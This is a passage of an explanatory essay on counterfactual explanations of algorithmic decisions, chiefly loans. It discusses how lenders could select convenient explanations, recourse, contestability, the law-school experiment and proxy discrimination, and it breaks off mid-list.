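The figure of 99.6% is high partly because most counterfactuals leave most features unchanged. The algorithm with the shortest explanations changed only 14% to 16% of the features on average, so it alone left out about 85%. Having the other algorithms to choose from makes it possible to leave out nearly any one of the remaining features. The measure also considers features one at a time. A bank that can omit income from one explanation and debt from another may not be able to omit both from the same one. Some of the omitted features may also have had little effect on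 the decision.

The figures for inclusion depend heavily on algorithms that change many features. One of them, GeCo, altered about 74% of all features in a typical explanation, and some of those changes were probably as unnecessary as the change to residence time in the Australian example. A provider using only the four algorithms that aim purely for small changes could include 36% to 37% of the features. It is therefore much easier to keep a feature out of a counterfactual explanation than to get an arbitrary one in.

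Brughmans and colleagues stress that counterfactual explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two rankings of the most important features, by contrast, may contradict each other. The applicant has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, since her explanation passes every check she could make.

The choice often gets little thought. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, 2024) reports an online study in which data scientists often resolved disagreements between explanation methods with ad hoc rules of thumb. According to Brughmans and colleagues, 84% of the practitioners interviewed for an earlier version of the paper encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they tended to use the method they knew best.

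### What a well-meaning bank would have to know

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook and that firms rarely justify. This is a problem even for a bank that wants to send the most useful counterfactual.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The applicant with 20 points might respond to the explanation about income by taking a new job at £45,000. Her time in the job would then fall to zero, giving her 45 + 0 − 20 = 25 points, and the bank would refuse her again. If she instead stays for two more years and her pay rises to £35,000, she has 35 + 20 − 20 = 35 points and gets the loan with a much smaller rise than the one in the explanation. Since the explanation left out her time in the job, she could not have known that it mattered.

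Another assumption is that the bank can compare changes in different features using only its training data. But the applicant cares about how much money, time and effort each change would take, which differs from person to person. Staying in a job for three more years, for example, is harder for someone with a better offer elsewhere than for someone who likes the job.

It is a mistake to treat features as relevant to only one decision, because changing them can affect other parts of a person's life. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man who is thinking of moving to a job with better health insurance. If an explanation leads him to stay in his current job, he may improve his chances of getting credit but be worse off overall. A higher income would help him in many ways besides getting credit, so it might be worth more to him than a change that is "nearer" under the bank's measure.

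Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, monotonic and binary. In a monotonic model, moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse. But a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the recommended value could end up worse off. Lenders also retrain their models regularly, and the explanations themselves can be a reason to do so. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many applicants follow the advice, they change the data on which the lender fits its next model. The old advice may then be invalid under the new decision boundary.

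The assumption that decisions are binary matters because lenders also set interest rates. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan does not learn how to get a cheaper one, and she may not realise that the explanation concerns a particular rate. The lender decides which rate to explain, and Barocas and colleagues note that it could choose the most profitable one.

A lender could make better guesses if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. But collecting this information would intrude on the privacy of the person whose autonomy the explanation was supposed to support. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox.

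These objections mostly concern counterfactuals as advice. An explanation that fails as advice can still be a true statement about a past decision, which is all someone needs to contest that decision. But which counterfactual a person receives also affects how well they can contest the decision. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, the explanation about income would lead her to the error, but the one about her time in the job would give her no particular reason to look for it.

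### Choosing an explanation on purpose

The bank's choice of explanation matters when its interests conflict with the applicant's. Goethals and colleagues adopt Bordt and colleagues' 2022 distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts. Data scientists looking for faults in their own company's model are in a cooperative context, and they benefit from having many explanations because each may reveal something new. A refused borrower who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial context, where the lender has an incentive to pick whichever explanation suits it best.

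*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), describes a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The bank does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. The explanation she receives is true and looks thorough, but it omits the counterfactual that could expose the bank to a complaint.

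*Explanation Hacking* (2024) gives this kind of selection its name and argues that explanations designed to offer recourse are prone to it, and that this undermines their ethical standing. The provider can do it without lying or altering the model. Goethals and colleagues list three ways to do it after the model has made its decision: switch to another explanation method, adjust the settings, or rerun an algorithm with a random component until it returns a convenient explanation.

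Goethals and colleagues also discuss motives other than hiding discrimination. A manufacturer might choose explanations that shift the blame for an accident to somebody else. A lender could give small, practical suggestions to applicants it likes and tell those it does not want that they would need to double their income. This would be discrimination even if the lender's model treated everyone alike, and testing only the model's decisions would not reveal it. Explanations can also be chosen for profit. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that combines explanations with advertising. As Goethals and colleagues describe the idea, a rejected job applicant might learn that she would have reached the next round if she had known the programming language Python, next to an advertisement for a Python course. The advice may be excellent, but she cannot tell whether it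 was chosen because it was the best available or because it would earn the most money.

Most of this is a warning about what firms could do. Brughmans and colleagues measured the opportunity for selective explanation, and the scenarios in Goethals and colleagues are hypothetical. One reason for the lack of real cases may be that few consumers receive such explanations at all, according to the advertising proposal. Another may be that selective explanation would be hard to detect from outside, since every explanation a firm sent would be accurate.

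### Would more explanations help?

The most obvious remedy is to send several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues thought a diverse set might often be more helpful than the nearest one alone. If the applicant with 20 points receives all three explanations, she no longer thinks the bank looks only at income, and she can choose the change that suits her without telling the bank anything about her life. Laugel and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and others in which people who received multiple explanations understood a model's classifications better and were more satisfied.

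Someone still has to select the set. In one simple version of the approach that Laugel and colleagues describe, the software looks for k counterfactuals $e_1$ to $e_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, e_i) \;-\; \mu \,\mathrm{div}(e_1, \dots, e_k)$$

The sum adds up the counterfactuals' distances from the applicant x, div measures how much they differ from one another, and μ sets how much that difference counts. A provider therefore has to choose k, μ and a definition of diversity, in addition to its earlier choices. Laugel and colleagues found many definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. Incomes of £45,000 and £60,000 are a diverse pair if diversity means distance between the counterfactuals, but they are practically the same explanation if it means using different features. Some methods rely on random variation and do not guarantee diversity, and many of them produce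 more repetition as the set grows. Even a diverse set can leave out a feature that the bank would prefer not to discuss.

Sending every counterfactual would remove the bank's discretion, but the applicant could not read them all. With 14 features, an explanation could change any of 16,383 combinations of features, even without counting the different amounts by which each feature could change. Brughmans and colleagues mention methods that merge many counterfactuals into one summary, but suspect that the disagreement would then be over which summary to choose.

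Larger sets of counterfactuals also make the model easier to copy. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist both diverse sets and interactive tools that let people try out changes. Such tools, like Credit Karma's credit score simulator, come closest to letting applicants decide which counterfactuals they see.

### Taking the choice away from the firm

Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which explanation method firms should use in which situation, after consulting the people affected. Until then, they would require firms to disclose their method and its settings, which Barocas and colleagues also regard as the absolute minimum. A prescribed algorithm would stop a bank from switching methods between applicants, but explanations could still differ between lenders. The two lenders with the same scoring rule also used the same algorithm and distance formula,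 but gave the applicant different explanations because their customers differed. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to fix the scales, the permitted features, the target outcome and any random element. Fixing more of these would leave less room to adapt the explanation to the person, which is a drawback because no method is likely to be best for everyone.

Disclosure has a similar weakness. An applicant who reads that her bank uses DiCE with certain parameters is unlikely to learn anything useful from it, although a consumer organisation or a journalist might.

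Brughmans and colleagues therefore favour review by a third party. The bank could still send each applicant one or a few explanations, but it would have to document how it arrived at them and submit its reasons to the reviewer, including its choices of data and model. With access to the model, the reviewer could also run other algorithms on the same refusals and see which features the bank's explanations consistently avoid. This seems the most promising remedy for deliberate selection, because it exposes the alternatives without overwhelming the applicant or publishing the model. However, the reviewer must examine more than the counterfactuals, because *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* shows that a firm can build a model whose explanations appear fair to auditors while some groups get far easier routes to approval than others. Reviewers would also need a standard for what counts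 as the applicant's interest, and there is no agreed standard yet.

Barocas and colleagues suggest that the law might place a fiduciary duty on the firm, an obligation to act in the applicant's best interests like the one a lawyer owes a client. This would address the firm's motive for choosing a counterfactual that doesn't serve the applicant. But even an honest bank would not know whether an applicant would rather wait, earn more or borrow less, so they also call for research on what people do after they receive an explanation.

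*Explanation Hacking* goes further and recommends that explanations aim at understanding instead of recourse. On that view, learning how the bank weighs income, job and loan would serve the applicant better than any of the three statements about them.

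## Why does a counterfactual not give the rationale for a decision?

Someone who asks a bank "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know which facts about her made the difference, what rule led from those facts to the refusal, or why the bank thinks the rule is a good one. The rationale for a decision is the rule and its justification.

At the bank that counts points, the relevant facts are the applicant's income, her time in the job and the size of the loan. The rule is the list of points and the threshold of 35. The justification might be that people with higher incomes and steadier jobs have repaid the bank more often, and that lending below 35 points would lead to more defaults than the bank can afford. The applicant learns only one of the relevant facts from the counterfactual about an income of £45,000, and she doesn't learn the rule or its justification.

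The same counterfactual can be true under different rationales. The bank may have chosen 35 points after studying defaults. It may have had money for only 500 loans this month, and the last successful applicant had 35 points. Or an employee may have typed 35 where the managers had agreed on 15. In each case £45,000 would have been enough, but the applicant should respond differently. In the first case she should ask for the study, in the second she should apply again next month, and in the third she should demand the loan at once, because her 20 points meet the threshold the managers agreed on.

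A counterfactual also does not show whether the model predicts the right thing. A lender might say it assesses whether people can repay, but train its model to predict which customers will be profitable. Someone who always repays early could then be refused because early repayment makes them less profitable. Huang and Grote mention several real models whose target differed from what mattered, including one that used health costs as a proxy for health needs.

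Even a much fuller description of the rule can fail to justify it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that firms send each counterfactual with a card stating when it holds. In the paper's example, a decision tree trained on German credit records refuses an applicant without savings and advises her to save 100 Deutsche Marks. The card adds that this will work only if she does not open a checking account. That is useful to know before reapplying, but the card does not explain why a checking account should count against her. The tree may have found a real sign of risk or a chance pattern in the data.

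### Which reasons does a bank owe an applicant?

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) distinguishes three ways of explaining what someone did. An intentional explanation gives the reasons the person acted on, a causal explanation gives the action's causes, and a normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of the action. If Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is a cause of the failure but not a reason she acted on. A counterfactual about a loan is closest to a causal explanation. It identifies a change to an input that would have changed the output, but it does not give a reason for lending to people who earn £45,000 and refusing those who earn less.

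Causal information of this kind still has value. Baron (2023) holds in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* that counterfactuals can, under certain conditions, capture what made the difference to a decision. Huang and Grote cite him against critics who argue that explanations of algorithms fail to do this. At the bank that counts points, income makes a difference because changing it alone changes the decision. But something can make a difference without being a good reason. If the bank tossed a coin to decide between two applicants with equal points, the loser could truthfully be told that she would have got the loan had the coin landed heads.

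Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people more than this because people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their interests to those in charge and to pursue them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning their lives around those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The interest is strongest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and her argument for a right to explanation applies to those.

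Different parts of self-advocacy require different information. To plan, people need the rules and reliable generalisations about what causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as what helps borrowers repay. Vredenburgh distinguishes these generalisations from the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, which link a model's inputs to its outputs. To influence the rules or challenge a decision, people need the rules and the main reasons for them. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant because of her credit score. She probably does not know that the employer uses the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use is questionable. Unless she knows the employer's reason, she has nothing specific to dispute.

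Sometimes the rule alone is enough to expose a mistake. Vredenburgh describes an Australian algorithm that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, although many of them had seasonal or insecure work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would assume that she earned about A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and might demand money back. She might learn from a counterfactual that she would have received no demand if she had earned A$15,000 that year, and she would conclude that she had earned too much. One sentence about the averaging would show her, and everyone else with seasonal work, what had gone wrong.

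A right to explanation also has to impose a tolerable burden. Simple explanations may leave out what people need, detailed ones may be too hard to understand, and adapting each one to its recipient would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. Where a model is too complex to describe, she suggests taking the rules from a simpler model that imitates it. This suggestion is less convincing, because the simpler model can match the original's decisions for most people but not for the applicant who is asking.

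Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject such a right. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy.

Philosophers who want justifications disagree about what they should cover. Huang and Grote think a justification should show that a model's predictions are reliable and that using it for everyone is fair and legitimate. In their view, experts test the model, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so properly. Dishaw (2025), whom they name as an opponent, holds in *The Right to Justification* that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu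 (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly want an algorithm to help people understand why its decision is correct. They think this would help people contest decisions more than access to the algorithm's inner workings would.

The dispute matters to a refused applicant. If a bank shows that its model is right about 95% of applicants, it has partly justified the model, but she can still ask why she should think she is not among the 5% it gets wrong. A counterfactual satisfies neither side of the dispute, because it contains no evidence about the model's record and, although it concerns her own case, gives no reason why the decision about her was correct.

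### When is a refusal a mistake?

Wachter and colleagues thought that people could contest some decisions without knowing any of this. If a counterfactual helps the applicant discover that the bank has recorded her income incorrectly, she doesn't need to know the points or the reasons for them, because the bank should not use a false figure under any rule. Their argument is good for mistakes of this kind, but an applicant may also believe that the bank had the right facts and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

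Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argued that an explanation can support such a complaint if people combine it with their intuitions. For instance, an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances will suspect that something is wrong with the model. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call this the most detailed account of how explanations help people contest decisions, but show that a conflict between an explanation and an intuition is weak evidence against the decision itself, even when the intuition is correct.

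They begin by defining what it means for a decision to be wrong. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the normatively correct decision is to lend to an applicant if she would in fact repay. "Normatively" refers here to the principle the bank has adopted, whether or not that principle is morally right. Nobody can know in advance who will repay, so the bank has to accept some risk. It might decide to lend whenever the probability of repayment is above a threshold τ of 80%. The epistemically correct decision applies this threshold to the true probability:

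$$d(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ p(x) > \tau, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here x stands for the applicant's true features, p(x) is the probability that someone with those features repays, and 1 means that she gets the loan. The bank does not know this probability either. Its actual decision relies on the model's estimate and on the features in its records, and either may be wrong:

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

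Suppose a model estimates that an applicant who earns £30,000 has a 78% chance of repaying a loan, and the bank refuses her. If 85% of people with her features repay, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, because she should have the loan by the bank's own standard. If only 70% repay, the refusal is epistemically correct, but refusing the seven in ten who would have repaid is normatively incorrect. Even a bank that follows its standard perfectly will therefore refuse many people it would have liked to lend to.

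Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone might fault a decision. They consider counterfactuals, anchors and LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple linear formula.

| Level | What is wrong in the loan case | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
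| Epistemic contestability | People with her features repay often enough to meet the bank's threshold | Errors in her data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor, with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | LIME, with a correct intuition |

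Only normative and epistemic contestability are grounds for reversing the refusal. Most models make mistakes about some people, so an error about a similar applicant does not show that this applicant should get the loan.

Suppose she learns that the bank would have approved her with an income of £30,500, at which the model's estimate is 81%. She may object that two people so alike should receive the same decision, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a continuity rule. If this rule is correct here, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be either the refusal or the approval. If 85% of people at both incomes repay, she should have the loan. If 70% do, the bank should refuse both applicants. The counterfactual is the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from it which decision is wrong.

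The continuity rule also does not always apply. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the first is legally an adult. The argument also requires the counterfactual to be very close. An applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she needed £45,000 can hardly claim that the two incomes are nearly the same, so many ordinary counterfactuals do not even establish that there is an error nearby.

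Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in 1,000 German credit records. A decision tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 Deutsche Marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This conflicts with the expectations that similar applications get similar decisions and that larger loans are harder to get. Even so, the error might be the approval rather than the refusal. The example is extreme because they searched all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual and let the tree grow without limit. The tree was correct on 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct on roughly 70%.

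### What would show that the refusal was wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. The most straightforward is an error in the applicant's data. If she really earns £36,000 and the bank shows her its records, she can correct the figure. If the bank also lets her run the model with other inputs, she can see whether the correction changes the decision. She needs to check this because a counterfactual at £30,500 does not guarantee approval at £36,000. If the model now approves her, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Wachter and colleagues had this situation in mind, but here she does not need the bank to choose a counterfactual that mentions income.

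Another kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about a person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the starting point for a random number generator, so a bank could easily have ended up with a different model that performs just as well. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 40 approve her while 60 refuse her. Only one decision can be epistemically correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the probability of an incorrect decision is at least 40%.

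That figure applies to a model picked at random before anyone knows what it decided. It does not mean that the refusal she received has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, all 60 models that refuse her are right, including the bank's. The disagreement does show that the outcome depended partly on luck. That seems a better reason to have a person review her case than to give her the loan automatically.

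The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which consists of facts outside the model's features that would change the decision. The applicant might have a signed contract for a better job, or a student accused of cheating might have handwritten drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. But a bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters. Some normatively incorrect refusals cannot be exposed this way. For example, no evidence available today would help an applicant who will repay only because she wins the lottery next year.

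They also offer a proof that ideal predictions from more evidence never produce more normatively incorrect decisions on average. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. If 85% of a group of applicants would repay and the threshold is 80%, the bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 15%. Suppose new evidence divides the group into two halves, with repayment rates of 95% and 75%. The bank now refuses the second half and is wrong about 40% of the whole group, mostly people who would have repaid. The bank may still be better off, because a threshold of 80% makes sense if one default costs it as much as losing four good customers. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but it can hurt applicants as a group. An applicant who chooses what to submit can avoid this by submitting only what helps her.

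This framework holds decision-makers to their own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside ethical objections to the principles themselves, such as the complaint that an 80% threshold is too strict. To raise such an objection, an applicant would need to know what the bank is trying to predict and how much risk it accepts. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system.

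### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or run again. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not justify overturning the decision. By this standard, the refusal that 38 more marks would have reversed might well deserve a review. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Freiesleben and colleagues agree that a nearby error can be a starting point for a complaint.

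Even so, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as firms now use them. Besides discrimination, they consider models that are accurate in general but wrong about one person. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat or other animal products. The link between veganism and fatigue is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so he could argue that the link does not apply to him.

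To make that argument, he would have to know how a vegan diet, iron, fatigue and his illness are connected. The counterfactual points him to his diet, but he has to work out for himself why diet might matter. If the hospital had given its reason, that vegans often lack iron, he would have seen the problem much more easily. The software might not even have shown him the counterfactual about diet, because it could have chosen one about sleep or exercise instead. Huang and Grote note that nobody can reliably select the most useful counterfactual without knowing where the model goes wrong, and developers who knew that would try to fix the model.

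Huang and Grote also discuss Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income for her. The cause may be a clerical error, an incorrect formula or outdated records. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake if it stated a ratio that she knew she already met, but the bank cannot ensure that she receives that counterfactual. They think it would be easier and safer to let her check her record. This is clearly right for a form with twenty entries. If a model draws on thousands of records, Wachter and colleagues' argument is stronger, because a counterfactual can at least narrow the search.

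Huang and Grote propose making counterfactuals more useful by letting people choose them. Instead of receiving one explanation, a refused applicant could ask the model questions, such as whether it would have approved her with less debt or a longer employment record. She could pursue her own suspicions and use what she knows about her life that the bank doesn't, and the bank would have less opportunity to pick a convenient answer. The number of questions has to be limited because unlimited answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model.

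The limit means she has to decide which questions are worth asking. She could begin with her most plausible suspicion or spread her questions over different parts of her life. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but cannot tell which of them matters. They therefore suggest adding a summary of the model's most influential features and, following Vredenburgh, case workers with legal and technical knowledge. These additions cost money, and Huang and Grote warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works by itself.

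Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, so the two papers agree on the most practical reform. By asking enough well-chosen questions, an applicant could discover more of the facts that affected the decision and perhaps the outline of the rule. But the answers would show only what the model would have decided, so she would still have to ask the bank why it uses that rule.

### When readers supply their own reasons

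People who are given no reason for a rule may invent one. An applicant told that they would have got a loan with more savings might assume that saving makes people more likely to repay, but the explanation does not support this. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data, which need not reflect causes. For example, a model might use rent to predict salary because people who rent penthouses tend to have high salaries, but renting a penthouse does not increase a person's salary.

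Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 93 participants to consider nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse, when advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

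For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with that characteristic to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary. The first rating measures belief in a correlation, and the second is meant to measure belief in a cause.

Participants who saw counterfactuals made stronger recommendations than the other two groups (p < 0.001 in both comparisons), which did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.74). Both groups that heard about the AI system expected closer links between the factors and salary than the control group did, but seeing counterfactuals did not reliably change this expectation (p = 0.36). The counterfactuals seem to have changed what participants thought would raise Tom's pay, but not how well they thought the factors predicted it.

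The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation. Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment too small to be fully reliable, so they repeated it with 271 new participants in six groups of about 45. Participants who saw counterfactuals again gave stronger recommendations. Half of the groups also read a note about correlation and causation. For participants who received counterfactuals, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations and not actual causes. The note lowered their recommendations (p = 0.01), which then no longer differed reliably from those of participants who had seen only the prediction.

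The setting was artificial, because changing any factor, even the office plant, was enough to reverse the prediction. Participants may have recommended a plant because it could do no harm. They still gave such factors low ratings overall, so few can have believed that plants raise salaries much. The counterfactuals made no reliable difference for the degree or the choice between public and private employers, which most people already regard as causes of higher pay.

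People can also misread counterfactuals as statements about the model in general. In a study reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants inferred a feature's effect from the direction in which the counterfactual changed it. Participants also assumed that patterns they saw for one applicant would hold for others, which is the same kind of mistake the man in the tax-bracket example made.

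If the model rewards savings, a borrower who saves more may get the loan whether or not saving makes her more reliable, so mistaking the correlation for a cause may not hurt her if she only wants the loan. The mistake matters more if she is deciding whether to object. An applicant who assumes that savings make people repay has little reason to ask the bank for its evidence, even if the bank has none. Tešić and Hahn did not test whether counterfactuals make people more willing to accept a bad rule, but their results make it a reasonable worry.

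## Can a counterfactual show that race affected a decision?

An applicant who can show that a bank refused her because of her race has grounds for complaint, even if she doesn't know the reasoning behind the bank's rule. Wachter and colleagues thought a counterfactual could sometimes provide this evidence. If the nearest counterfactual changes her race, the decision depended on race. If her race stays the same, it may still have mattered, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

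As with savings in the linear scoring rule, the first of these inferences works only if the counterfactual contains no unnecessary changes. Suppose the software tells a Black applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she had been white and earned £45,000. If this is the nearest counterfactual, the model must refuse a Black applicant who earns £45,000, so race makes a difference. If it is a weak counterfactual, the higher income alone might have been enough.

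The counterfactual does not have to be the nearest. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) defines a weaker condition, which is that a set of changes reverses the decision but no smaller part of it would. Anyone with access to the model can test whether a change of race was necessary by putting the applicant's real race back, keeping the other changes and running the model once more. This takes far less computing than proving that a counterfactual is the nearest.

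The applicant learns only that race determines the outcome at £45,000. At her actual income of £30,000, the model might refuse white applicants too. To show that she would have got the loan on that income if the bank had recorded her as white, a counterfactual must change only her race. Wachter and colleagues add that proving race influenced a decision does not establish illegal discrimination, since its use may be justified.

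### The law-school experiment

The asymmetry appears in an experiment that Wachter and colleagues ran on records of law students. They trained a neural network to predict a student's first-year average grade from three inputs: race, grade-point average before law school (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). Fairness researchers use these records because models trained on them tend to be biased against Black people, so Wachter and colleagues expected a bias and could check whether the explanations revealed it. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units each. The paper reports 941 weights, though a network of that shape has only 521, including the constant terms.

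A predicted score of 0 meant an average grade. For each of five people, the search looked for the smallest change that would bring the prediction to 0, using three measures of distance in turn.

The first was the sum of squared changes. The records code race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, and the search treated this code like any other number, so it produced races of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran each search twice, once with race fixed at white and once at Black, and kept the closer result. The races now made sense, but the GPAs did not. One student needed a GPA of 8.4 and another needed −1.6. GPAs vary much less than LSAT scores, so an absurd change in GPA can add less to the sum than a modest change in LSAT score.

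For the second measure, they divided each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, which kept the GPAs within a normal range. For the third, they summed the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). They recommend this third measure and used it to produce the final explanations.

| Person | Race | GPA | LSAT | Predicted score | Change needed for an average score |
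|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | LSAT of 34.0 |
| 2 | white | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | LSAT of 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | LSAT of 33.5 and being white |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | LSAT of 35.8 and being white |
| 5 | white | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | LSAT of 34.9 |

One model scored all five people, but only the explanations for the two Black students mention race. Person 5 had a lower GPA and a much lower LSAT score than Person 3, yet got a higher predicted score. Unless lower grades and LSAT scores raise the model's prediction, Person 5 must have benefited from being white. The explanation for Person 5 does not show this, because it changes the LSAT score but not the student's race.

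The search did not prove that its answers were the nearest, so strictly speaking the explanations for Persons 3 and 4 are only strong hints, though the comparison between Persons 3 and 5 supports them. Neither Black student learns how much race mattered, because both explanations also raise the LSAT score. In the second run for Person 3, the search looked for the LSAT score that would have been enough for a Black student, but the method keeps only the nearer answer. Reporting both scores would have shown the disadvantage in exam points.

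The third measure also has a problem with race if more than half of the people in the data are white, because the MAD of race is then zero and the formula would divide by zero. Someone then has to decide how large a change of race is compared with, say, a five-point change in exam score. If they make it large enough, the nearest counterfactual will mention race only if no other change would work.

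### How race stays out of an explanation

In Asher and colleagues' example, a bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got it on €50,000 if she had been a man. The bank's statement holds her other features fixed, including her sex, so €100,000 is only what the bank requires from a woman in her position. Once a search that favours short explanations has found a sufficient income, it does not need to include her sex.

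Asher and colleagues therefore think an adequate explanation must expose any bias that could be unfair to the person who requested the explanation. No distance measure can ensure this by itself, because someone has to specify which biases matter to that person.

Software that gives advice often leaves out race on purpose, because people cannot change it. Huang and Grote observe that few features are useful both for recourse and for proving discrimination, since most characteristics that decision-makers may not use are ones people cannot easily change. They conclude that a single counterfactual cannot serve both purposes. In their example, an employer's model rejects a man called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white.

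Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even though it is not the nearest. It contains no unnecessary changes, because it changes only race and that change is needed to alter the decision. They also think race need not have been the main reason for the rejection. They therefore object to the proposal in *Explanation Hacking* that firms should give whichever explanation best helps a person understand a decision. An employer could follow that advice by citing experience, which would leave Kenji without his strongest ground for complaint.

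Many models never receive race as an input. No counterfactual about such a model can mention race, and a bank that uses one can truthfully say that changing an applicant's race in its records would make no difference. But proxies can still give the model this information, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) points out. The applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with a different postcode. This helps her detect discrimination only if she knows that mostly Black people live in her area and mostly white people in the other one. She may well know that, but she is less likely to know that the length of a credit history can stand in for age.

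*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) shows why changing the protected attribute is a poor test when there are proxies. Its example concerns sex and uses a set of German credit records in which all the single people who applied for a car loan were men. Suppose one model approves all single people who want a car loan, and another approves them only if they are men. The two models make the same decision about every applicant in the records. But if we change a successful applicant's sex to female, the first model still approves the loan and the second refuses it, so by this test, only the second model is biased. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of models can be constructed whenever a proxy exists.

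Sonna and Grastien propose a different test, which uses a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. For one applicant, Yahya, five features guaranteed a favourable decision, including being single and wanting a car loan. None of the five is sex, but only men in the records have all of them, so Sonna and Grastien count the decision as proxy discrimination. Changing only Yahya's sex would not reveal this, because the five features would still guarantee the same decision. However, the test requires knowing which combinations of features occur in reality, and the absence of such women from 1,000 records could be due to chance. The test also does not show by itself that the model treated comparable women worse.

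### Checking one attribute at a time

Even if a model does receive race and sex, checking each of them separately may not reveal discrimination. Huang and Grote consider three statements about a rejected job applicant:

- If you were white, you would have been offered an interview.
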